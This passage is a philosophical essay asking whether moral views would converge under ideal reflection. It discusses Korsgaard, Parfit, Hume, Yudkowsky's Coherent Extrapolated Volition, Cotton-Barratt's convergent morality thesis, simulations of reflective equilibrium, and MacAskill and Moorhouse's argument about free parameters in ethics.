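Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) reaches much the same conclusion by another route. The *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* explains that she takes acting to be making yourself the cause of some end. This means that you have to take suitable means to the end, and that you, rather than some impulse in you, have to be its cause. Korsgaard thinks this requires acting on principles that you could will as universal laws, as Kant's basic principle of morality demands. Every being that acts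 would then be subject to the same standard, including beings that share no history with us.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, accepts for the sake of argument that this standard is part of agency, and asks why anyone should be an agent. The rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but they don't give you a reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent except that it doesn't aim to constitute itself. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can reply that it is happy with "shmaction". To answer it, she would need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and she couldn't derive that reason from the standards of agency.

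Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess. People can stop playing chess and consider whether it is worth playing, but when they consider whether agency is worth having, they are still asking for reasons and responding to them, which is what agents do. Even someone deciding whether to end his life uses the standards of agency to decide. So a shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is already exercising agency. Ferrero allows that some creatures could be wholly indifferent to reasons, but they don't take part in the argument.

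This is a good reply for ideal reflection, because the people whose convergence is in question reflect, and anyone who reflects is already an agent. But it does not show that they would all endorse the standards they use, still less that those standards are moral. Ferrero says he is not trying to derive particular norms, and he notes that some critics think agency offers too little to derive them from. This is the more serious difficulty for someone who hopes for convergence, since agents could share the same standards and still disagree about particular norms, just as chess players accept the same rules and disagree about the best move.

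### Parfit's Convergence Claim

Parfit looked for agreement about normative truths rather than about what rational agents want. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that there are truths about what people have reason to do, and that these are not facts about the natural world. He thought people have to judge such truths by what seems plausible after careful thought, which he called intuition, because they can't see them, establish them by experiment or derive them from the meanings of words.

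Disagreement threatens this view. According to *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018), Parfit worried about disagreeing with people who respond to the same evidence as we do, whose judgement has been as reliable as ours, and who are no more likely to have been misled. If two equally good thermometers give different readings and you can't measure the temperature any other way, you have little reason to trust either. Likewise, if people would still have conflicting intuitions under ideal conditions, nobody could be confident of having found a normative truth. Parfit feared that such disagreement would cast doubt on whether anything matters.

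His answer was what he called the Convergence Claim. A set of seminar notes on the relevant chapter, *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013), gives its conditions. People would have similar normative beliefs if:

- they all knew the relevant non-normative facts;
- they used the same normative concepts;
- they understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
- no distorting influence affected them.

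Parfit predicted that under ideal conditions, nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar moral beliefs. He allowed for exceptions because even careful people make mistakes. He regarded the prediction as empirical, although deciding which conditions are ideal is a normative matter. One condition is that people are free from any "distorting influence", which can't include moral error itself, or the claim would be trivial.

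Parfit supported the prediction by explaining existing disagreements in ways that don't count against it. People disagree partly because they have different religious and factual beliefs, favour their own interests and hate to lose face. Some accept the same principle but apply it differently, as monogamous and polygamous societies may do. Others use the word "ought" in different senses. Parfit also thought that some questions have no precise answer, such as whether people who give a modest part of their income to the poor are acting wrongly by not giving more.

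These explanations cover many actual disputes. But if a question has no answer, as in the last kind, ideal reflection can at most lead people to agree that it has none, and they would still have to decide what to do. The seminar notes also question whether "distorting influence" can be a neutral term. Parfit counts attachment to one's existing beliefs as a distortion, which could disqualify a religious believer just for being steadfast.

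Parfit's best example of agreement is that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, and that undeserved suffering is also bad from an impartial point of view. The Stoics and Kant seem to deny the first claim, but Parfit thinks that theory misled the Stoics and that Kant used "bad" to mean "morally bad". The notes raise the possibility that people agree about suffering only because "suffering" already means something bad. Even if the agreement is substantive, Marta and Owen couldn't tell from it whether the doctor may kill the patient to end the suffering.

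### Climbing the same mountain

Parfit also tried to show that moral theories disagree less than they seem to. He revised three traditions into what he considered their best forms. His Kantians follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. His rule consequentialists follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. His contractualists, like Scanlon, follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

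Parfit wrote that Kantians, rule consequentialists and contractualists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". He argued that everyone has a reason to want what is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh it. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that would make things go best. He also argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, so his Kantians and rule consequentialists must choose the same ones. He thought that nobody could reasonably reject these principles either, so the contractualists would probably choose them too.

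Philosophers from all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view. They also dispute his premise about impartial reasons, and his argument fails without it. For example, a mother might have decisive reason to reject a principle that is best overall but requires her to let her own child die.

Baumann grants Parfit's whole argument but objects that it leaves an important disagreement about why acts are wrong. Suppose all three theories forbid a doctor to kill a patient who has not asked to die. The rule consequentialist says this is wrong because a rule against it has the best results, while the Kantian says it is wrong because nobody could will a principle that permitted it. These explanations can't both be right. Baumann compares the problem to that of a passenger whose train is late. A signal failure or a staff shortage would explain everything the passenger can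 see, so the passenger has no grounds for believing one rather than the other. Similarly, if moral theories match in all their verdicts, we can't tell from the verdicts which theory is true. Baumann argues that this undermines Parfit's realism, which requires that people can discover moral truths.

The objection matters less to someone who only wants people to agree about what to do. Followers of three theories with identical verdicts could live under the same laws and agree about every case. But Parfit's argument is about theories he had revised, and real people need not accept the revisions. Shinger, for example, who has already reflected as carefully as anyone could ask, might judge each act by its results rather than by the best rules. He would then reach different verdicts from Parfit's rule consequentialist.

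### Truth without agreement

Parfit thought that his realism depended on convergence, but realism in general does not. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends a strong realism on which there are objective moral truths that are not natural facts. He considers the argument that, because the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we do not, there is no objective truth about slavery. The conclusion doesn't follow, because those Greeks may have been wrong. Disagreement that persisted under ideal reflection wouldn't rule out an objective truth either. A definite number of birds flew over Athens on the day Socrates died, but no amount of reflection would lead historians to agree on it.

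Disagreement could still be evidence against realism without refuting it. Moral opinions vary as widely as you would expect if they reflected people's ways of life. Realists need another explanation of why so many people have missed the truth, and Enoch thinks they can provide one. But according to *An Alternative to Relativism*, without convergence it seems hard to maintain that moral beliefs are true or false in a non-relative way.

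Some people may also be able to reach a truth that others can't. Suppose Shcanlon's premises are true and Shinger's are false. Shcanlon would then have found the truth, but he would have no argument that Shinger, given his own premises, had to accept. Smith agrees with the philosopher Sarah McGrath that a realist can consistently hold this view. He rejects it because he thinks morality is supposed to let people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and it couldn't do this if even ideal reasoners couldn't discover what it required.

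Finally, people may find the moral truth and ignore it, and if externalists are right, they may have no motivation to follow it. Smith and Korsgaard would deny that such people were fully rational, so they expect people whose moral beliefs converge under ideal reflection to share some motivation as well. A realist who accepts externalism need not expect this.

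## Convergence from shared human nature or shared problems

People could also come to agree about morality even if there is no independent moral truth and no standard of reasoning that binds everyone. Nearly everyone finds the smell of rotting meat disgusting because human bodies are alike. Towns that have never heard of one another may all adopt rules about who gives way at a junction because drivers everywhere need to avoid collisions. Moral views might likewise converge because people have the same feelings, or because they face the same problems and only a few solutions work.

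### Hume's common point of view

David Hume thought that moral judgements depend on feeling, especially sympathy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes sympathy as the ability to share other people's feelings, beliefs and emotions. It seems a poor basis for agreement, because people feel more for a friend than for a stranger. If people judged only by these feelings, two people would often judge the same woman differently just because only one of them knew her.

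In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume answered that people correct for this by taking up a "common point of view". A man who calls someone his enemy doesn't expect his listeners to share his hostility. If he calls the same person cruel, he sets aside his own quarrel, considers how that person treats others, and expects his listeners to feel as he does.

*On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord 2009) rejects reading Hume's standpoint as a version of Firth's ideal observer. Ordinary people can consider how someone's character affects those around them, but nobody can know and imagine every fact at once, as Firth's observer must.

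Two people who take the same point of view will agree only if they then feel the same, and Hume didn't think reason could guarantee this. Hume wrote in *Sources of Morals*, a modernised text of the same work, that reason can show which actions are useful, but people who were indifferent to an end would also be indifferent to the means. People prefer useful actions to harmful ones because they care about the happiness of mankind. So Hume's account gives no reason to expect agreement from beings who don't care about human happiness.

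The account leaves many questions open even among people who do care. Marta and Owen can both feel for patients in pain, and for disabled patients who fear that relatives will press them to die. Their sympathy explains why they both hate cruelty, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one group against the other. Marta also objects to the injection even when everyone it affects is content with it, so more sympathy with those people might not change her mind.

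### Acting on the wishes people share

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) relied on human similarity to address what people should build a superintelligent AI to do, given that its programmers might be badly wrong about morality. He proposed that the AI work out what humankind would want under better conditions and act on those idealized wishes where they agree.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. But the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Extrapolating people's volitions means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

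A majority would not be enough for the AI to act, and a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict. Yudkowsky said he had changed his mind about some of these rules within two days and might still drop the whole proposal.

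The proposal assumes that people are similar enough to agree about some important things, but not about everything. Yudkowsky allows that humankind may not want anything coherent. He expects some agreement because many disputes come from factual mistakes, poor thinking or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that goodwill adds up in a way that hatred doesn't. The wishes of people in two hostile nations cancel out because they are opposed, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, reinforce each other.

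Marta and Owen both wish dying patients well but still disagree, though, so goodwill doesn't settle what to do. Yudkowsky also worries that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice on reflection. The other 80% could then agree on rules that the 20% would find appalling, such as letting anyone with a powerful enough computer create conscious beings and torture them.

The condition that people "had grown up farther together" makes it harder to treat the proposal as a prediction about human nature. If the AI models people who influence one another for many years, some of their agreement may come from that influence, and the same people might have reached very different views if they had reflected separately. Coherent wishes therefore wouldn't show that people were alike to begin with, though this may not matter to Yudkowsky, who wants to find wishes that humankind can act on together.

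### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a bolder claim on 15 March 2024, in a post for the EA Forum's Draft Amnesty Week, which encouraged people to publish unfinished drafts. His "convergent morality thesis" says that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would roughly coincide. He compares this to moral realism, because we could think of whatever these minds converged on as the good, but the thesis doesn't require independent moral truths.

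An anti-realist has reason to call a group's convergent values accurate only if we belong to that group. If a large class of alien minds converged on values that we would reject even after ideal reflection, an anti-realist would have no reason to call those values accurate.

Cotton-Barratt puts the probability of the thesis at about 75%, though he doesn't consider the number robust. Two years earlier he had said 60%. His evidence comes mainly from human beings:

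- When people reflect, they tend to reach answers and arguments that would have persuaded their former selves.
- He is more likely to move towards the views of clever people who have thought hard about a question than they are to move towards his.
- If he had to hand someone the keys to the universe, he would care less about their current moral views than about whether they would try hard to work out what was right and then do it.

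He finds these intuitions stronger for morality than for taste in art. He reasons that if reflection brings human views closer together, what people want is probably not just arbitrary. He also finds it fairly implausible that reflection would stop having this effect somewhere between human minds and alien ones. But he admits that his intuitions are stronger for people from similar cultures, and that his evidence about distant cultures comes mostly from philosophers of the past.

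A commenter replied that humans may share some moral assumptions and a method for improving on them, but not enough to converge. The commenter added that conformity could explain the overlap, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. Being able to persuade our former selves is especially weak evidence of convergence, because Singer and Scanlon could each have persuaded their younger selves at every step, yet they ended up disagreeing with each other.

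### From shared rules to shared ends

Cotton-Barratt also imagines two societies, one that values paperclips most and one that values staples most. Both would probably forbid stealing and try to put resources where they did the most good, because such rules help a society produce huge quantities of anything. The two societies would still value different things. He takes seriously the possibility that human morality is similar, with some parts that any society could derive and others that are specific to humans.

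Thomas Hobbes, and more recently David Gauthier, tried to base morality on rules that self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. This approach could also lead unrelated societies to similar rules, but it works best when nobody is much stronger than anybody else. If the paperclip-makers became powerful enough to take the staple-makers' steel safely, they would lose their reason not to steal it.

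Another commenter supported Cotton-Barratt by pointing out that birds, bats and insects all evolved wings independently. The comparison helps explain why societies share rules, since they all have to deal with theft just as all flying animals have to deal with air. But wings are only a means, and animals can use them for different ends. A bat may use them to catch insects and a butterfly to reach flowers.

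People who agree about means may also stop agreeing as they become more capable. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare someone who wants to own as many books as possible with someone who finds it useful to be well read. Both buy books at first, but the collector carries on long after the reader has enough. Likewise, two people can both support better health care today even if one thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well and the other thinks that what matters is getting what you want. If they had far more control over what lives were like, the first might aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might think such a life worth very little.

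A defender of the thesis could reply that means sometimes become ends. People who keep promises because it benefits them may come to care about honesty for its own sake. Cotton-Barratt thinks something like this has happened to human morality. Much of it developed because it helped societies produce and feed more people, but he believes moral reflection has since taken us beyond that purpose.

If the paperclip-makers and the staple-makers both came to value honesty for itself, they would share an end but still disagree about what to make from the last ton of steel. If human values no longer serve the purpose that shaped them, something other than that purpose must keep those values in agreement.

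### How far convergence would extend

Assuming that human morality has outgrown its original purpose, Cotton-Barratt gives a 40% chance that each person would end up with significantly different values. He gives a 15% chance that many humans would converge because of features peculiar to humanity, and a 45% chance of convergence that includes at least some alien minds.

These guesses don't fit easily with his 75%. If they cover all the possibilities, ordinary reflection accounts for only 45 of those 75 percentage points. The only other route he describes is a kind of bargain, in which beings who can't communicate predict one another and adopt a common aim. To supply the remaining 30 points, such bargains would have to succeed in more than half of the cases where ordinary reflection fails. A commenter objected that people bargain precisely when they haven't converged, and Cotton-Barratt replied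 that he wasn't sure there was a clear line between the two. But someone who has only struck a bargain may have a reason to abandon it if the terms stop suiting them, whereas someone who has come to share the aim still wants it. If bargains don't count, his estimate for convergence is closer to 45% than to 75%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three similar scenarios, all under good conditions, where convergence means reaching the correct view and being motivated by it. In the first, beings with different preferences barely converge. In the second, humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them. In the third, a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

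Like Cotton-Barratt, they find the humans-only scenario less likely than many people suppose. If people had only shared but unspecific preferences to go on, they say, the precise agreement needed for a near-best future would be like two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. Something about the world itself would have to lead people to the same view. Perhaps the arguments for one view are much better than the arguments for the others, or perhaps good experiences incline whoever has them to believe that they are good. But either should influence other kinds of beings too, so if humans converge this precisely, aliens and AIs probably converge with them.

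Cotton-Barratt's reason is simplicity. If everyone diverges, or if many kinds of mind converge, one basic pattern holds for all minds. The view that only humans converge requires the extra assumption that human minds are unusually close to one another relative to their distance from other minds.

Simplicity is a weak reason here. People with normal colour vision mostly agree about which of two flowers is redder. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so they would sort the flowers differently. The agreement is, unsurprisingly, limited to creatures with eyes like ours. Humans also share a recent ancestry and similar brains, so we already know that their minds are unusually similar. We don't know whether they are similar enough to reach the same values after long reflection.

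*Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that moral views would converge. It argues that people who start with very similar values can diverge when they get a better picture of the world, for example when they stop believing in God or change their minds about free will. Suppose Marta and her sister both oppose euthanasia because they think life belongs to God, and both lose their faith. Marta might find that she still cares about the ban on killing, while her sister might conclude that the ban never had any basis apart from their faith.

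The haystack argument is more convincing, but only when agreement has to be very precise. Similar feelings might be enough to lead all reflective humans to reject torture for fun, or even to accept roughly the same law on euthanasia, while a being without those feelings might never agree with them. It is therefore plausible that only humans would converge on rough agreement, even if they are unlikely to agree as closely as MacAskill and Moorhouse need.

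The cause of convergence might affect only some minds. If minds learn that pain is bad by feeling it, humans and many aliens might agree that it is bad, while a mind that couldn't feel pain might never see why. Cotton-Barratt could count this as wide convergence, since he suggests that the minds that converge might mostly be ones that evolved in social settings. MacAskill and Moorhouse could not count it as broad convergence if it excluded most AIs.

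MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad, because they think people can achieve more if it is. Suppose there is almost no convergence and you hold a billionth of the world's power. They estimate that even if you spent your life making yourself a hundred times more powerful, the future would reach only about a millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. If convergence is broad, the future is likely to be much better by your standards, and they think you could add more value by slightly raising the chance that humanity survives.

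Cotton-Barratt also gives less weight to the possibility that everyone's values diverge, partly because his own later values would then be as foreign to him as anyone else's. A commenter questioned this because a person's values after reflection might still depend on their culture or favour their own interests, and so stay closer to their present values than a stranger's would. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the point and said he hadn't properly explored what such a world would be like because in some sense he didn't believe in it.

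## Why careful reflection might lead people apart

Philosophers who expect people to keep disagreeing under ideal reflection can't attribute the disagreement to a mistake, so they usually argue that facts and logic leave some moral questions open. They think people answer them differently because they start with different values or reflect in different ways.

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

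Gibbard imagined a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what his victims feel. His aims fit together, he reasons without error, and however long he reflects, he still wants to torture people. Sharon Street (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009) accepts that such a character is possible and that he has good reason to torture.

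According to Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values, given the facts. Nothing in Caligula's values counts against torture, so on this view he isn't making a mistake about his reasons. The rest of us care about his victims, so we still have excellent reasons to lock him up, and we can call him vicious.

A realist like Parfit would say that Caligula has made a mistake. If another person's agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, Caligula has missed this truth. But he might never see it, because he already knows all the other facts and there need not be an argument for it from premises he accepts. Parfit could treat him as one of the exceptions the Convergence Claim allows. Korsgaard would say instead that Caligula is incoherent, but this depends on her claim that reasons are public.

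A coherent eccentric is also harder to imagine than to describe. The title of Street's paper refers to a man, invented by Parfit, who cares about pain like anyone else, except when it falls on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, repeats her point that his story becomes complicated if his indifference ends when Tuesday arrives. On Monday he plots to make sure he suffers the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. Similarly, a Caligula who sometimes pitied his victims, or wanted his guards to love him, would have conflicting desires, and reflection might change him. The example works only if he has no desire that could turn him against torture, and few if any human beings are like that.

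If a consistent, well-informed Caligula is possible, facts and consistency alone can't ensure that every thinking being reaches the same moral views. Ordinary people might still agree about cruelty because they have similar starting points. Street, who thinks evolution shaped those starting points, accepts that people's reasons overlap because of their shared nature and circumstances. In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure (2020) defends a version of Street's theory that gives a larger role to the history people share. This could explain why members of one society agree, but it gives less reason to expect agreement between societies with separate histories.

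### Two utilitarians who disagree

People who have much more in common than Caligula and his victims could also disagree after careful reflection. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ethics contains many free parameters, or questions that facts and consistency don't settle. They imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, so they want to maximize total happiness minus suffering.

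Suppose Ines and Tomas both want there to be as much happiness as possible. They still have to decide what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. Ines might think deep calm is the best possible experience, while Tomas prefers wild joy. If Ines filled a galaxy with calm minds, Tomas might think she had wasted most of it. The best experiences might also be ones that nobody has had yet, or that nobody could have while remaining the same person.

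MacAskill and Moorhouse add that Ines and Tomas would have to agree about which kinds and sizes of brain produce happiness most efficiently. This is partly a factual question, which they could answer with full information once they agreed on what counts as happiness and how to measure it. But they would still need a way to compare calm with joy, which full information wouldn't provide. If a realist is right that one experience really is better, there is a fact for them to discover. An anti-realist can't appeal to such a fact, so the argument applies mainly to anti-realists who expect convergence.

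People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle. They must decide what makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from lives going well, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. They must also decide whether a second copy of a happy world is worth as much as the first. People who agree that it is worth less could still disagree about how much less.

Two people who are likely to agree on each question can still be unlikely to agree on all of them. Suppose they answer ten independent questions and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a hundred questions, it is less than one in 30,000.

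This result depends on the ten questions being independent. If one general principle settled all ten, and the two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on that principle, they would also have at least a 90% chance of agreeing on all ten answers. Someone who hopes for convergence can reply that moral questions are connected in this way, and that reflection largely consists of finding out how. This reply is reasonable for some questions. For example, a person's view of what makes a life go well might settle many questions about health care. But it is hard to see what principle would both settle how to compare calm with joy and appeal equally to Ines and Tomas.

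They might also disagree about which principle to adopt because people can reflect in different ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention how people resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much weight they give to intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. For example, Marta might keep an intuition that Owen would give up for a simpler theory.

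### Walking without a map

People agree about many moral questions today, but their views might move far apart if they reflected for longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the two are bound to be close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse also picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which chance affects each step.

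In the simplest version, two people start at the same point on a line. At every step, each tosses a coin and moves one unit left or right. Half the time they move in the same direction, so the gap between them doesn't change. Otherwise they move in opposite directions, and their relative position changes by two units. The average squared change per step is therefore half of four, or two. Because the steps are independent, the average squared gap after *n* steps is 2*n*, and the typical gap is the square root of that. They are typically about 4.5 units apart after 10 steps and about 45 after 1,000.

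Now suppose that before each coin toss, a pull moves both walkers a fixed fraction of the way back to the point where they started. The gap grows at first but soon stops growing, because the pull moves a walker back more when they are farther away. The table gives the typical gap for different strengths of pull.

| Pull toward the common point at each step | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
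|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 45 | 447 |
| 1% of the distance | 4.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% of the distance | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

So even a weak pull makes an enormous difference in the long run. But after ten steps, a pull of 1% is almost impossible to notice, since it reduces the gap only from 4.5 to 4.3. If people have taken only the first few steps of moral reflection, how much they agree today may be very weak evidence of whether there is a pull.

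People who expect convergence and people who expect divergence disagree largely about whether anything pulls people toward the same views as they reflect. A realist might think that good arguments lead people toward the truth. Cotton-Barratt seems to assume some such pull when he takes his own experience of reflection as a sign that views would converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human preferences are enough, and they think future technology could also make each step of reflection change people's views more. People might alter their own minds, or rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

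A pull can keep each person's views stable without making them converge. Suppose Marta's temperament pulls her toward one point and Owen's pulls him toward another, fifty units away. Both will seem to be settling as they reflect, but they will stay about fifty units apart. Even a pull toward the same point doesn't bring people to exactly the same place. With a pull of 10%, the walkers remain about three units apart however long they walk, which could be close enough for a law on euthanasia but too far for Ines and Tomas.

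The random walk is a simplification. People read the same books and answer one another's arguments, so their steps aren't independent. If they often moved in the same direction for the same reason, the gap would grow more slowly even without a pull. People also usually have reasons for changing their minds, while a random step has none. Someone who thinks better reasons tend to persuade people will say that the random walk leaves out the most important part of reflection. That may be right, but they need to explain why those reasons would seem better to people with different starting points.

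### Ten agents and one method

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a computer simulation to test whether people who follow the same method would end up with the same principle. Each simulated agent tries to reach reflective equilibrium by making a principle fit its judgements about cases.

In the model, a case consists of yes-or-no answers to five questions, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle, or rule, has two parts: a central case, or paradigm, and a tolerance, which sets how many answers can differ from the paradigm before a case no longer counts as similar enough. There are 128 possible rules, excluding those that accept every case or none, so two agents who each picked a rule at random would choose the same one less than 1% of the time.

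The agent has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. It takes up one case at a time. If it has no intuition about the case, it follows its rule. If its intuition and its rule agree, it classifies the case that way. If they conflict, it can change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or put the case aside for later.

For example, suppose the members of a hospital ethics committee start with the same rule about when a doctor may help end a patient's life. In their paradigm case, the patient asks to die, is dying, is in severe pain, understands the alternatives and has the family's support. The rule also allows cases that differ from the paradigm in one of these five ways. The members then consider a case with two differences, in which the patient isn't dying and the family objects, and they all feel that the doctor may help.

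This case differs from the paradigm in two ways, so the rule forbids what the members feel is permissible. One member raises the tolerance to two differences and now accepts 16 of the 32 possible cases. Two others keep the tolerance but change the paradigm, one to a patient who isn't dying and the other to a patient whose family objects. Both accept only six cases, but not the same six. A fourth decides that the intuition was wrong and keeps the old rule. All four began with the same rule and intuition and followed the method correctly.

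Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents and counted how many different equilibria the agents reached. They varied the share of cases that came with an intuition, from 2% to 100%, and set the starting tolerance at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A tolerance of 0.2 permits one difference in five. Some agents usually changed the central case, some usually changed the tolerance, and others chose among the four strategies at random.

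When the ten agents started with different rules, they typically reached close to ten different equilibria. They converged more when they started with the same rule, but they moved further apart as the number of intuitions increased. In the model, each intuition can conflict with a rule, and each conflict gives the agents another chance to make different choices. The effect of adding intuitions is surprising if you think of them as evidence that should bring people together.

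Agents that usually changed the tolerance stayed closer together than agents that usually changed the central case, because they had fewer ways to change their rule. But an agent that usually changed the tolerance could become so strict that it accepted nothing, if it started with a low tolerance and met a run of cases it wanted to reject.

The communities came closest to a shared equilibrium when all the agents started with the same rule, deliberated in the same way, had the same number of intuitions, agreed on which features mattered most, and considered the cases in the same order. Even then, they could fail to reach one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried arranging the intuitions around a single feature, so that agents felt inclined to accept a case only if it had that feature. This helped when agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases, but made no noticeable difference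 when they had more. More often than not, the agents' final rules didn't overlap substantially.

The agents reached individual equilibria but not a shared one because an agent's rule only has to fit that agent's own judgements. An agent can achieve this fit in several ways, and its choices limit what it can do later. Agents in the model can't reverse a judgement, a restriction Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose to guarantee that every agent would reach an equilibrium. They argue that real people, who don't have such help, should find it harder to reach one.

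That argument is stronger for individual equilibrium than for agreement between people. If agents could reopen old cases, fewer of them might reach an equilibrium, but those who did might recover from an unlucky early choice and end up closer to the others. The agents also never talk to one another or hear an argument, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would converge faster and more reliably. They mention judges, who follow earlier rulings and so don't each work out the law alone. But this kind of agreement might depend on which judge happened to rule first, so it wouldn't show that the judges were right.

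### Why reasonable people disagree

Rawls, who developed the method these agents follow, didn't expect it to make everyone agree about morality. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that lasting disagreement is the normal result of people reasoning freely. He called the causes the burdens of judgement, and distinguished them from prejudice, selfishness and stupidity. Reasonable people disagree partly because evidence can be complex and conflicting. They may also weigh the same considerations differently, or apply a vague concept differently in a hard case. Rawls thought that people's experience over their whole lives affects how they weigh evidence and values, and that in a modern society, with its many occupations and groups, any two people's lives differ enough to cause disagreement.

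Marta and Owen could agree that a patient's wishes and the ban on killing both matter. But if Marta has spent twenty years caring for disabled people whose lives strangers think are not worth living, and Owen has spent twenty years working in a hospice, they may weigh the two differently without either being careless or biased.

Ideal reflection would remove some of these burdens. With full information, complex evidence would no longer divide people, and with enough imagination Marta could learn what Owen's years in the hospice were like. But she would learn it as someone who had already spent twenty years doing something else. If reflection gave them both the same memories in the same order, they might agree, but it would be odd to call that two people's views converging.

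Rawls was writing about citizens of free societies, not people with unlimited time, so his argument doesn't prove that ideal reflection would fail to produce agreement. He also didn't conclude that there is no moral truth. He thought that citizens who recognise the burdens of judgment shouldn't use state power to impose their whole outlook on others. He hoped that people who never agree about what makes a life good could still support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons.

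### Values that reflection doesn't settle

Carlsmith's doubts about ideal selves suggest that reflection may be able to lead the same person to several different sets of values, not just one as assumed so far. Lukas Gloor develops a similar idea in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He calls a person's values under-defined if all the facts about that person still don't determine a unique set of values as theirs.

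Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where people can think for as long as they like and run experiments on simulated copies of themselves. They still have to decide how to use the retreat. If Marta goes alone, loneliness might affect her thinking. If she brings friends, she might come to share their values because she is fond of them. The retreat also pauses the outside world, so nobody needs her help while she thinks. Gloor suggests that people who would devote their lives to an urgent problem might never form that commitment in a place where nothing is urgent. Marta could make any of these choices sensibly, and different choices could leave her with different values.

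If this is true of many people, it makes agreement between them less likely. Suppose Marta and Owen have become so alike that each has a 60% chance of ending up against euthanasia and a 40% chance of ending up in favour. If they reflect separately, they have only a 52% chance of agreeing (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Gloor doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem, because a person may not care about the questions that reflection leaves open. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which can mean having the body of a marathon runner or a sprinter. Someone who learns that there is no single ideal of fitness may be unable to choose between the two, or may be strongly drawn to one. Likewise, a person who wants to do good may find one moral theory compelling while believing that equally careful people will prefer another.

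This is why Gloor opposes a common argument for keeping an open mind and acting as if careful thinkers would converge. The argument is that if they would all agree, it is important to find out what they would agree on, and if they wouldn't, it hardly matters what anyone does. Gloor discusses this as a wager on moral realism, but he defines the relevant kind of realism by its prediction that philosophically sophisticated people would converge.

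He accepts the wager for people who have no firm moral convictions, because they lose nothing by waiting. But suppose a woman has thought hard about the alternatives and devoted her life to preventing suffering. If careful thinkers don't converge, open-ended reflection could replace her aim with one that is no more correct, and by her present standards that would be an important loss. She cares about suffering because of what it is like for those who suffer, so learning that others would disagree doesn't remove her reason for preventing it. How far she should defer to future reflection therefore depends on how likely she thinks convergence is.

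One commenter asked how anybody could safely form moral convictions while still confused about basic matters such as consciousness. The commenter expected to hear new arguments in future, and saw no way to guarantee that a conviction would survive them except by refusing to listen. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that you won't change your mind, which a person can have while staying open to unlikely surprises.

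This answers the worry about closed minds, but the woman might still overestimate how well she understands the alternatives. Gloor recognises this, and recommends early convictions only to people who understand their options well. His argument shows that she has something to lose by deferring to reflection, but she still has the ordinary reason to reflect, which is that she might discover a mistake.

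### Is the target really so narrow?

Ines and Tomas agree about almost everything, and most people would be delighted to live in either of their futures. Their disagreement seems disastrous only if a future has to be almost exactly right to have most of the value it could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this assumption in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it achieves at least half.

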